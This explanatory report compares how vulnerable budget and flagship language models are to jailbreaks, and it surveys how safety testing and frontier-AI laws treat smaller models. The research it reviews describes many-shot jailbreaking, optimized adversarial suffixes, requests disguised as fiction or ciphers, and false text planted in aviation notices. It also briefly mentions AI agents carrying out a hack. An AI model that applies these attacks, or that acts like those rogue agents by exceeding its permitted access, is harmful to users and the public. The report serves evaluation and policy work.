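*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests each, spread evenly over cybercrime, fraud, misinformation, harassment and subjects close to weapons of mass destruction. Each model got the requests twice, first in plain form and then wrapped in published jailbreak prompts. An automated classifier judged whether the model had complied, and a person rechecked about 80 replies per model. The last column shows how many replies to the jailbreaks neither clearly refused nor clearly complied.

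| Model | Plain requests succeeded | Jailbreaks succeeded | Unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 21.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 9.2% |
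| Mixtral-8x7B (47B) | 6.0% | 41.0% | 5.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 1.8% | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 13.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Vulnerability falls steeply as model size increases in both families, but the biggest drop in each coincides with changes other than size. Pal ran the small models locally, compressed to four bits per parameter, and used the large ones through hosted services, which had different sampling settings and may have had filters. The 70B Llama also belongs to a different release from the 1B and 3B models.

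Pal ran the two smaller models in each family in the same way, so they give the cleanest comparisons. Success fell by 19.6 points from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 7B and by 11.8 points from Llama-3.2-1B to 3B. Both drops exceed the margin of error of about 7 points. Size therefore probably explains part of the trend, though perhaps not the whole fall to 13% or 17%.

Two models had results far from what their size would predict. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was less than half as vulnerable as the similarly sized Llama-3.2-3B. Mixtral did much worse than the 70B models. Its score is less surprising given that it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token. But DeepSeek-V3 has the same kind of design and was among the most robust models. Mixtral is also the oldest of the twelve models, so older safety training could explain its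 result just as well.

### Why jailbreaks widen the gap

The smallest and largest Qwen models were 10 points apart on plain requests and 58 points apart with jailbreaks. Pal found that most of this increase comes from where each model started, rather than from jailbreaks doing far more damage to small models.

The calculation uses log-odds. If an attack succeeds with probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

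ln(p / (1 − p)).

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. Suppose plain requests succeed 2% of the time against a flagship and 20% against a budget model, and a jailbreak adds 2 to the log-odds of both.

- For the flagship, the odds are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Multiplied by 7.4 they become 0.151, which is a success rate of 13%.
- For the budget model, the odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. They become 1.85, which is a success rate of 65%.

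The jailbreak multiplied both models' odds by the same amount, yet the gap between them grew from 18 points to 52.

Among Pal's twelve models, the shift ranged from 1.7 to 2.9. It averaged 2.3 for the small models and 2.0 for the large ones, but that difference may come from errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of safe replies as harmful and missed 10% of harmful ones, the corrected averages would be 2.59 and 2.56. A 1% false alarm rate matters because plain requests succeeded against the best models less than 2% of the time.

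A buyer who sees two low failure rates on plain requests should therefore compare them as a ratio. A model that fails 2% of the time has about twice the odds of failure of one that fails 1% of the time, and the same shift of 2 raises their rates to 13% and 7%. Pal's plain test ranked the twelve models almost exactly as the jailbreak test did, but it greatly understated how often each would fail under attack.

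### Errors by the judge

Pal's judge was least reliable on the weakest models. Its agreement with the human reviewer, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. A confused reply that repeats pieces of a harmful request is easy to mistake for help.

As a harsh check, Pal assumed that the judge had wrongly counted every unclear reply as a success and subtracted them all. The small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, compared with about 16% for the large ones. But Phi-3.5-mini, which had been 8 points behind Llama-3.1-70B, was now almost level with it.

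A faulty scoring method can also make two models' safety look more different than it is. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first scored models by searching their replies for stock refusal phrases. By that measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B and 40.8% against Llama-3.1-8B. But the search only matched phrases typed with straight apostrophes, and Llama-3.1 often refused with curly ones. When another model judged the content of the replies, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%.

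### The same data and the same safety training

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) controlled the training more tightly than anyone can with a commercial model family. They took models of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters that other researchers had pretrained on the same data recipe, and gave them all the same safety training. At each size they used three pretraining runs and repeated the safety training four times on each, so no average depends on a single model. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

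On average, 78.4% of answers were not refusals at 150 million parameters, 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion. There were essentially no prompts that the smallest models refused every time, while the 1-billion-parameter models refused 11.6% of prompts every time. The same refusal training evidently had more effect on the larger models.

These numbers measure failures to refuse rather than harm, and a tiny model can fail to refuse by producing nonsense. The judge also mislabeled many refusals. Checking its labels by hand lowered the average across the full set of 150 models with 1 billion parameters from 0.528 to 0.278. The smaller models were also pretrained for fewer steps, so size was not quite the only difference.

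Chang and colleagues mainly studied which jailbreaks work on which models. For pairs of models, they measured how closely the prompts' success rates on one model correlated with those on the other. The correlation was 0.984 when the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of their safety training, 0.811 when they had separate pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. The best of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the best on a model from another pretraining run only 27% of the time.

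A budget model that is pretrained separately, then, will probably have some weak spots of its own, even with the flagship's data and safety training. This could be why the jailbreak NBC News used worked so often on GPT-5 mini and never on GPT-5. Such weak spots also limit what a company can learn about its budget model by attacking only the flagship.

The random element also makes small gaps hard to interpret. A single model was typically about 3.4 points from the average for its data recipe, so two models with the same recipe and size could easily differ by 9 points. Pal's 11.8-point gap between the two small Llamas is only a little larger than that, although the two experiments used different prompts and judges.

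### Attacks that work better on larger models

Other researchers have found no size effect, or the opposite one. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested model families from 7B to 70B with *HarmBench* (2024), their widely used set of harmful requests and automated attacks. As Pal recounts, they found no link between size and robustness within a family, and argued that training data and procedure matter more. Pal's small models were mostly far smaller than 7B, so both results can be right. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, which Pal also summarizes, tested about 60 small models and found a 1.6B model four times as easy to attack with direct requests as its 12B sibling.

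In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable. They had one model write an elaborately disguised version of each harmful request, then used the target model's weights to tune the attack before turning it back into text. In the Qwen2.5 family, the attack's success rate rose to 71.6% at 14B and fell to 26.4% at 32B. In Qwen3.5, it peaked at 71.6% at 9B and was 45.0% at 27B. In Gemma, it peaked at 65.4% at 12B and was 37.4% at 27B.

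Pal tested two of the same pairs of siblings, and in both pairs the order is reversed.

| Model | Pal's jailbreak prompts | Attacks tuned by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 70.8% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6% | 31.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.8% | 44.6% |

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the disguised requests already worked slightly more often on the larger model in each pair before any tuning. For example, they worked 15.6% of the time on the 3B Llama and 12.4% on the 1B. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to follow a complicated attack, and more to work out what the attacker wants. Models of middling ability would then be the most vulnerable, but they didn't test this idea. An attacker can't tune attacks this way on a commercial model, because the weights are secret.

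In one experiment, model size made no visible difference to how often prompt injection worked. Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, planted false text in NOTAMs, the official notices that warn pilots of hazards such as a closed runway, and asked models to assess the danger. The text misled seven open-weight models, ranging from 8B to 120B parameters, between 52.9% and 63.9% of the time, with no trend by size. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B were less than a percentage point apart, as were those for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

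This evidence is weaker than it looks because Brooker didn't run the same notices without the planted text in this part of the study, so some failures may have been ordinary mistakes. With about 140 attempts per model, the study could also have missed a difference of 10 points. In OpenAI's test of whether users could override higher-ranked instructions, the smaller gpt-oss model was clearly easier to trick.

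### What size could change

A larger model may be better at recognizing disguised harmful requests, though in Niloy and Rahaman's tests its advantage depended on the disguise. When they presented a harmful request as fiction or a hypothetical, Llama-3.2-3B gave at least some harmful content 82% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 26%. When they hid the request in a code or cipher, both models did so 60% of the time. Each figure comes from just 50 prompts, and nobody has yet properly checked the judge against human labels.

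Pal looked for the same ability in two models by measuring how far apart their internal activations were when they refused and when they complied. In Phi-3.5-mini, the two groups of activations were 6.8 standard deviations apart on plain requests and 4.0 apart with jailbreaks. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, jailbreaks nearly erased the distinction, reducing the distance from 1.6 to 0.4. Phi is the larger of the two but still a small model, and the difference between them may be due more to Microsoft's training than to size.

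Size may also affect how much a model learns from adversarial training, in which developers train it on attacks so that it resists them. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) tested open models, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Before this training, larger models weren't consistently harder to fool, but they improved more from the same number of adversarial examples, although training on each example takes more compute when the model is bigger. If the finding carries over to chat models, a budget model would benefit less than a flagship from the same safety data. GPT-6 Luna fits that pattern. It remained much easier to jailbreak on biology than Astra despite similar training.

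Greater ability can also make a model easier to attack. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled a long prompt with made-up conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then added a real harmful question at the end. Larger models tended to need fewer of these examples before they complied, because they are better at picking up a pattern from the prompt. A budget model that makes poor use of long prompts could therefore be safer against this attack, though the same weakness makes it worse at tasks such as summarizing a long report.

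Some automatic attacks also succeed more often on larger models. One method searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes a model comply when added to a request. According to earlier work that Pal cites, its success rate on models distilled from DeepSeek rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion.

The success of a jailbreak also depends on how capable the attacker is. Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, had models attack one another in hundreds of pairings. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Someone who uses a strong model to write jailbreaks would therefore find it easier to jailbreak a budget model than the same provider's flagship. A budget model that stays on sale for a year also faces better attackers by the end of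 that year.

A small model that complies with a harmful request may still give little usable help. In Niloy and Rahaman's experiment, 29.1% of replies contained at least some harmful content, but the judge rated only 2.6% as fully usable. Llama-3.2-3B complied at least partly in 30.8% of its replies, compared with 20.0% for the 14B Phi-4, yet it gave three fully harmful replies out of 250 and Phi-4 gave seven. Those counts are too low to prove a difference, but they show why a high attack success rate on a small model can overstate the danger.

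### Whether refusals survive distillation

Companies often make small models by distillation, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers shouldn't assume this preserves the larger model's refusals.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with small models that could already refuse harmful requests. They trained each one on harmless instructions. The training gave equal weight to matching the correct answers and matching the next-token probabilities of a larger model from the same family. One version of the training text included the usual chat template, which marks where each turn in a conversation begins, and the other was plain text. They then tested every model with harmful requests in the chat format. The table shows how often the models complied.

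| Student and teacher | Test | Before | After, plain text | After, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B from 8B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3B from 8B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 2B from 9B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 2B from 9B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B from 7B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen 3B from 7B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

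The training data contained nothing harmful, but compliance with harmful requests rose in all six comparisons that used the chat format. Plain text weakened refusals less, but the students also learned less from it. Llama's score for following instructions rose from 19.8 to 24.8 with plain text and to 29.0 with the chat format, so a developer who checked only usefulness would choose the format that weakened refusals more.

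Budathoki and colleagues attribute the rise in compliance mainly to the student's format, but their results don't show this clearly. Gemma complied with 18.3% of the SORRY-Bench requests when only the student used the chat format, and with 16.9% when only the teacher used it. Compliance jumped to 51.4% only when both used it.

Training a model to copy another model's refusals can also make it less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected the answers of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models to copy those answers, then tested them on different prompts. The jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, and repeat runs averaged 19.7%. It rose from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9%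 for Llama-3-8B, though the increase for Llama-3-8B could be chance. All three models also got worse at school mathematics.

The students may have learned from their teacher, o1-mini, to discuss sensitive subjects without learning where to stop. A judge model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning safe answers that discuss a sensitive subject in some detail. Removing the borderline answers from the training data reduced or reversed the damage. So a budget model that copies its flagship's careful partial answers could become willing to discuss sensitive subjects without learning to judge what is safe to say.

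The smallest student model had the largest increase in vulnerability, but size doesn't fully explain the results. Vulnerability rose by 16.6 points in the 2B model and by 6.8 points in a 12B Gemma from a later generation, but it rose more in Llama-2-13B than in the smaller, newer Llama-3-8B.

The method of copying may also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe a parallel study in which learning the teacher's probabilities did about 50% more damage than learning from its written answers alone. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that safety alignment broke in student models that saw only a teacher's harmless answers and never a refusal.

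These results show that a company can't assume a distilled model is as safe as its teacher, or as safe as the student was before distillation, so it has to test the finished model. They don't imply that Haiku or Luna has lost its refusals, because none of these teams repeated safety training after distillation, which a company would normally do before selling a model.

### From small open models to commercial tiers

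Pal's most alarming results come from models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, and commercial budget models seem much stronger than those. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only commercial budget model in the experiment, behaved like the large open models. Jailbreaks succeeded 13.4% of the time against Flash and 9.4% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap of 4.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 4.4. That gap is much smaller than the one between Qwen2.5-0.5B and 72B.

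The log-odds calculation carries over better than the raw rates. On OpenAI's standard test of severe biology requests, GPT-6 Luna failed 1.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0.2%. Against jailbreaks, Luna failed 27.0% of the time and Astra 1.8%. Astra's log-odds of failure rose by about 2.2, within the range Pal found. The same rise would have taken Luna from 1.5% to about 12%. The standard test results would therefore predict roughly 10 of the 25 percentage points between the two models against jailbreaks, and the rest suggests that Luna was especially weak against those jailbreaks. This estimate is rough because the two tests used different requests and Astra's 0.2% is rounded.

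Brooker's aviation study also tested current commercial models from the same families. This time it used real notices, and the planted text was written in the style of a NOTAM. The table shows the number of failures in 80 attacks on each model.

| Model | Passed on the false text as real | Rated the hazard too low |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 | 5 |
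| GPT-6 Luna | 32 | 27 |

Luna did far worse than Astra on both measures. The gap between Haiku and Opus is small enough to be due to chance, especially because Brooker used only 24 different pieces of planted text. Brooker had found no size trend among the open models, so either commercial tiers differ in more than size or the cruder attacks in that part of the study hid a real effect of size.

A short instruction removed the problem in all four models. Brooker told them that the free text in a notice can't override its official codes, and that they should report any contradiction. On 40 attacks written after the instruction was final, none of the four relayed false text or underrated a hazard.

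However, the cheaper models raised more false alarms. With the instruction in place, Opus flagged none of 60 genuine notices and Astra flagged 2, while Luna flagged 11 and Haiku 34. Many of Haiku's flags concerned real quirks in the data, but a pilot who gets a warning on more than half of routine notices will probably stop reading the warnings.

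## Which models must be tested and documented

Brooker could test Luna and Haiku without their makers' permission, but outsiders learn about a company's own pre-release tests only if the company publishes them. No American state required companies to publish them until California's law took effect in January 2026. Before that, each company chose which models to write a system card for and could easily leave out the smaller ones.

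### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano to developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said there wouldn't be one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The exemption also covered the full-size model, which beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, so price wasn't the reason.

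AI researchers accused OpenAI of lowering its standards for transparency. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 didn't need the same reporting as a more capable model because it offered no new modalities or ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, OpenAI's best reasoning model.

That argument is a reasonable basis for skipping some tests of dangerous abilities, but a poor one for publishing nothing, because a system card also covers refusals and jailbreaks, and a model can be less intelligent than o3 and much easier to trick. The rule would also exempt nearly every budget model, since they are almost always less capable than the company's best model.

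OpenAI published safety scores a month later, when it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and opened its Safety Evaluations Hub website. On StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test where higher is safer, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, behind both o3 and the ten-month-old GPT-4o mini, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT*. On jailbreaks written by people, it scored 0.96. The scores may be so far apart because, in earlier system cards, OpenAI scored StrongReject only on the 10% of jailbreaks that worked best for each prompt.

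VentureBeat reasonably took the 0.96 as a sign of robustness in typical use, but an attacker will look for the jailbreaks behind the 0.23. Developers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month without either number. The critics were right about at least this model, which had a weakness worth documenting and did worse than an older budget model on the same test.

### GPT-5.4 mini, nano and Pro

By March 2026, OpenAI was documenting its small models. Its post *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* refers readers to an addendum to the GPT-5.4 system card for the two models' safeguards. The post itself has about twenty rows of benchmark scores and no refusal or jailbreak rates, much like the GPT-4o mini post two years earlier.

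How far a small model falls behind the flagship depends on the task, so a company can't clear GPT-5.4 mini for every risk by pointing to a single overall gap. At operating a computer, mini scored 72.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, and nano scored only 39.0%. On a difficult coding test, all three were within 6 points of each other. On finding details in very long texts, mini scored 33.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 79.3%.

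In *Oh baby*, the small alignment lab Telos found a safety difference between mini and nano that their overall scores didn't show. Across 58 prompts in 11 risk classes, mini scored 0.942 and nano scored 0.930. But nano averaged only 0.41 on the twelve prompts framed as fiction and scored zero on six of them. In one scripted conversation, a user in distress insisted that the AI character they were talking to was a real partner. Mini said at once that it wasn't a person and later directed the user to crisis help, while nano stayed in character and never mentioned crisis help.

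Telos wrote and scored the test itself, and twelve prompts is a small sample. The total can't be a plain average over the 58 prompts, because with twelve of them averaging 0.41, that average would be at most 0.88. Telos must weight the prompts in some other way. Nano is available only through the API, where OpenAI recommends it for jobs such as sorting and extracting data, so a developer who used it for a companion app would be going against that advice. Still, that developer would have found no warning in a system card for GPT-5.4, or even in one for mini.

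Providers don't always document their most expensive models. GPT-5.4 Pro was the most expensive version of GPT-5.4, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI apparently gave no public reason for leaving Pro out.

In the GPT-5 generation, Pro was the ordinary reasoning model with extra computation running in parallel. If GPT-5.4 Pro works the same way, it probably refuses much as Thinking does, but its dangerous abilities could be greater because extra computation helps with hard problems. That matters because Thinking was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for a High rating in hacking. Tests on Thinking can't set an upper limit on Pro's abilities the way tests on Sol did for GPT-5.6 Luna.

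OpenAI now documents its cheaper models more regularly. In late 2026, the updates listed on its *Deployment safety* page included an addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra and another for an October update to GPT-6 Luna. Under OpenAI's 2025 reasoning, neither model would have needed an addendum.

### What American law covers

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (single additions or multiplications), including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Price, number of users and test scores aren't part of the definition. One of the law's main duties is to post a report before making a new frontier model available to others, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025).

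The largest companies must summarize in the report how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law doesn't require refusal rates, jailbreak scores or results on self-harm, so a company could comply and still tell a buyer almost nothing about how the model responds to ordinary users.

SB 53 has no special rules for budget models. A developer has to report on one only if the model's own training passes the threshold. How the model is made could affect which training counts. A company that shrinks its flagship by cutting out parts of the network and then retraining it would be modifying an existing model, so it might have to count the flagship's training too. It probably wouldn't have to do so if it trained a new small network on the flagship's answers.

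New York tried to close that gap but later abandoned the attempt. The original RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A budget model distilled from one of them for $20 million would therefore have counted as a frontier model.

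The amended law dropped both the cost threshold and the distillation clause, according to the law firm Cooley in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Only California's definition remains. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The distillation clause will therefore never apply to anyone, although older summaries of the act still describe it.

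| Rule | Models covered | A distilled budget model |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Only if its own training passes the threshold |
| New York, original act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Covered above $5 million |
| New York, amended act | Over 10²⁶ operations | Only if its own training passes the threshold |
| EU | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Covered above the threshold, with lighter duties possible |

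Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California may revise its own law, SB 53, which didn't cover the hack by OpenAI's agents in July (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). SB 53 also requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

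### The EU's lighter route

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they meet their duties for such models by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Among these rules, only the Code directly addresses models that resemble one the company has already assessed. It allows lighter assessment if the company shows that the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, separately for each risk, such as biological weapons or hacking.

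The reference model must meet these conditions:

- It has been through the full assessment, the company has judged its risk acceptable and the EU's AI Office has the report. (A model already on the market when the Code came out also qualifies.)
- The company knows enough about its design, abilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There is no other good reason to think its risk is unacceptable.

The new model must meet these:

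- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, beyond a negligible margin, on any of the relevant quick benchmarks.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour, access or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

Suppose a company sells a flagship called Oak and a distilled budget model called Twig, and wants to take the lighter route for Twig's biological weapons risk. It first checks that Oak can be the reference. Oak qualifies because it has been through the full assessment, the AI Office has the report, and the company built Oak and so knows it well. The company also has no good reason to doubt that Oak's risk is acceptable, as it would if someone had since found a universal jailbreak that got weapons help out of Oak.

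Next, the company considers how Twig could cause harm. The main danger is the same as with Oak, that a novice asks for help making a known pathogen, so Twig passes. Then it runs quick biology tests on both models, with these invented results:

| Test | Oak | Twig |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 52% | 44% |
| Laboratory protocols | 68% | 61% |
| Designing genetic sequences | 47% | 23% |
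| Predicting RNA properties | 35% | 41% |

Twig is weaker than Oak overall but beats it by 6 points on RNA, so on a strict reading Twig fails. In a similar real case, Haiku 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences, although Anthropic reports that it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences. Twig's developer could argue that a 6-point lead on one skill adds no real danger when Twig is so poor at design, but it would then need evidence beyond the quick benchmarks.

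If Twig had scored 34% on RNA instead, the company would still have to consider behaviour and safeguards. If jailbreaks for biology worked 27% of the time on Twig and 2% on Oak, and Twig also had the simpler filter, Twig would fail here too. GPT-6 Luna and Astra differ in about this way. The company could give Twig Oak's filter and test the combination again.

If Twig passed everything, the company wouldn't have to use outside evaluators for the risk of biological weapons, or give independent researchers free access to Twig to study it. It would still have to run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office and explain why it had used no outside evaluators. Then it would go through the same steps for hacking, where Twig might pass easily.

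The Code is stricter than a rule based on ability alone, because a less capable model can still fail if it is easier to jailbreak. It also stops a company from relying on a reference model that never had a full assessment. Its weakness is that the condition on behaviour and safeguards depends on what the company knows. The benchmarks measure ability, so a company that never ran a thorough jailbreak test on Twig might truthfully say it knows of no difference. Requiring a jailbreak test on both models would fix this, and the test could be largely automated.

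### Why a compute threshold misses capable models

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports this figure from Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic's way of counting is therefore close to California's, and most of the year's Claude models seem to fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model.

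Radar Digital doesn't list the models, so it's unclear whether Haiku 5.5 is one of them. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that several earlier Opus models took less. If so, only some flagships would exceed the threshold, and nearly all the cheaper models would fall below it.

A rough calculation shows how far below it a small model could be. Pretraining takes about

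6 × parameters × training tokens

operations. A model with 20 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training text would need 6 × (2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of the American threshold and less than half of the EU's. With the same amount of text, a model would need more than 400 billion parameters to reach 10²⁶. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, and the EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a heavily trained small model could still pass the European threshold. Otherwise the EU's lighter route wouldn't matter, because the heavier duties wouldn't apply in the first place. (The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to decide to do so.)

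More efficient training can also bring models of a given capability below the threshold. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms. If a flagship took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and better methods made training three times as efficient, a developer could build an equally capable and equally dangerous model with 10²⁶. SB 53 applies only above that number, so the new model would be exempt from the report.

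Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, so the public hasn't lost any documents yet. But SB 53's reporting rule wouldn't stop Anthropic from withholding a system card for a model under the threshold. It could give the reason OpenAI gave in April 2025, that the model isn't a frontier one, and that reason would now be valid under the law. Anthropic proposes judging models by their final abilities, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building new models. A rule based on ability could cover Haiku 5.5 even if its training took little computing power.

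### Lighter duties or equal ones

The best argument for lighter requirements on budget models is that a flagship's results can set an upper limit on what the same provider's weaker models can do. If experts spend weeks failing to get a working weapon design out of Opus 5.5, repeating the exercise with Haiku is not worth the effort. Anthropic skipped such trials for Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

A provider can apply conclusions about its flagship to a less capable model even when the two are close in capability. Anthropic applied its conclusions on the higher thresholds for Opus 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, though the two scored 169.12 and 167.93 on its capability index. This reasoning is sound if Opus was clearly below the thresholds, because Sonnet only has to be no more capable than Opus. It would be much weaker if Opus had been only just below them.

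Heavy requirements could also backfire. If every small release needed months of expert testing, companies would update budget models less often, and customers would stay on old ones longer. A delay as long as the wait for Haiku 5.5 could reduce safety more than the extra testing improved it.

The case for equal duties rests partly on the fact that a budget model can have many more users. Suppose a flagship handles 10 million conversations a day and gives a harmful answer in one of every 100,000, while the budget model handles 100 million and gives harmful answers at twice that rate. The flagship then gives 100 harmful answers a day and the budget model 2,000. Even if each of the budget model's harmful answers did only a quarter as much harm, it would still do five times as much harm in total as the flagship.

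A stronger reason to test budget models separately is that they can have weaknesses the flagship doesn't, which testing the flagship would not find. The flaw that Telos reports in nano is one example, and the experiments on separately pretrained models suggest that such flaws are normal. Anthropic also notes that a less capable model can still pose a risk by behaving in ways its developer didn't intend.

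Each argument holds for different tests. Companies can reasonably carry over the flagship's results from expensive tests, such as expert trials on weapons, when the flagship passed comfortably and quick tests confirm that the budget model is weaker at every relevant skill. They should test the budget model itself for refusals, jailbreaks, prompt injection and conversations with people in distress. Skipping these tests would save little money because they are mostly automated, and they measure what differs most unpredictably between models from the same provider. The budget model's own document should also include the results, with absolute scores, so that readers don't have to follow a chain of references, as they do with Google's documents.

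### Safety spending by tier

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to publish how much they spend on safety for each model tier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest, with a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic designed it to show how fast AI development is moving, not to compare the work behind Haiku and Opus.

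Companies' accounts of individual tests, such as OpenAI's human testing of GPT-5 and Anthropic's work on the internals of Sonnet 4.5, suggest that the larger models get most of the testing effort. These accounts don't show how much safety training each model received.

A spending figure for each model would also be hard to interpret. A company might pay once for a set of refusal examples, use it to train all its tiers and charge the whole cost to the flagship. The budget model would then seem neglected even though it was trained on the same examples. It would be more useful to know how many hours of expert testing each model got, how much computing power went into automated attacks on it, and which of its test results came from another model.
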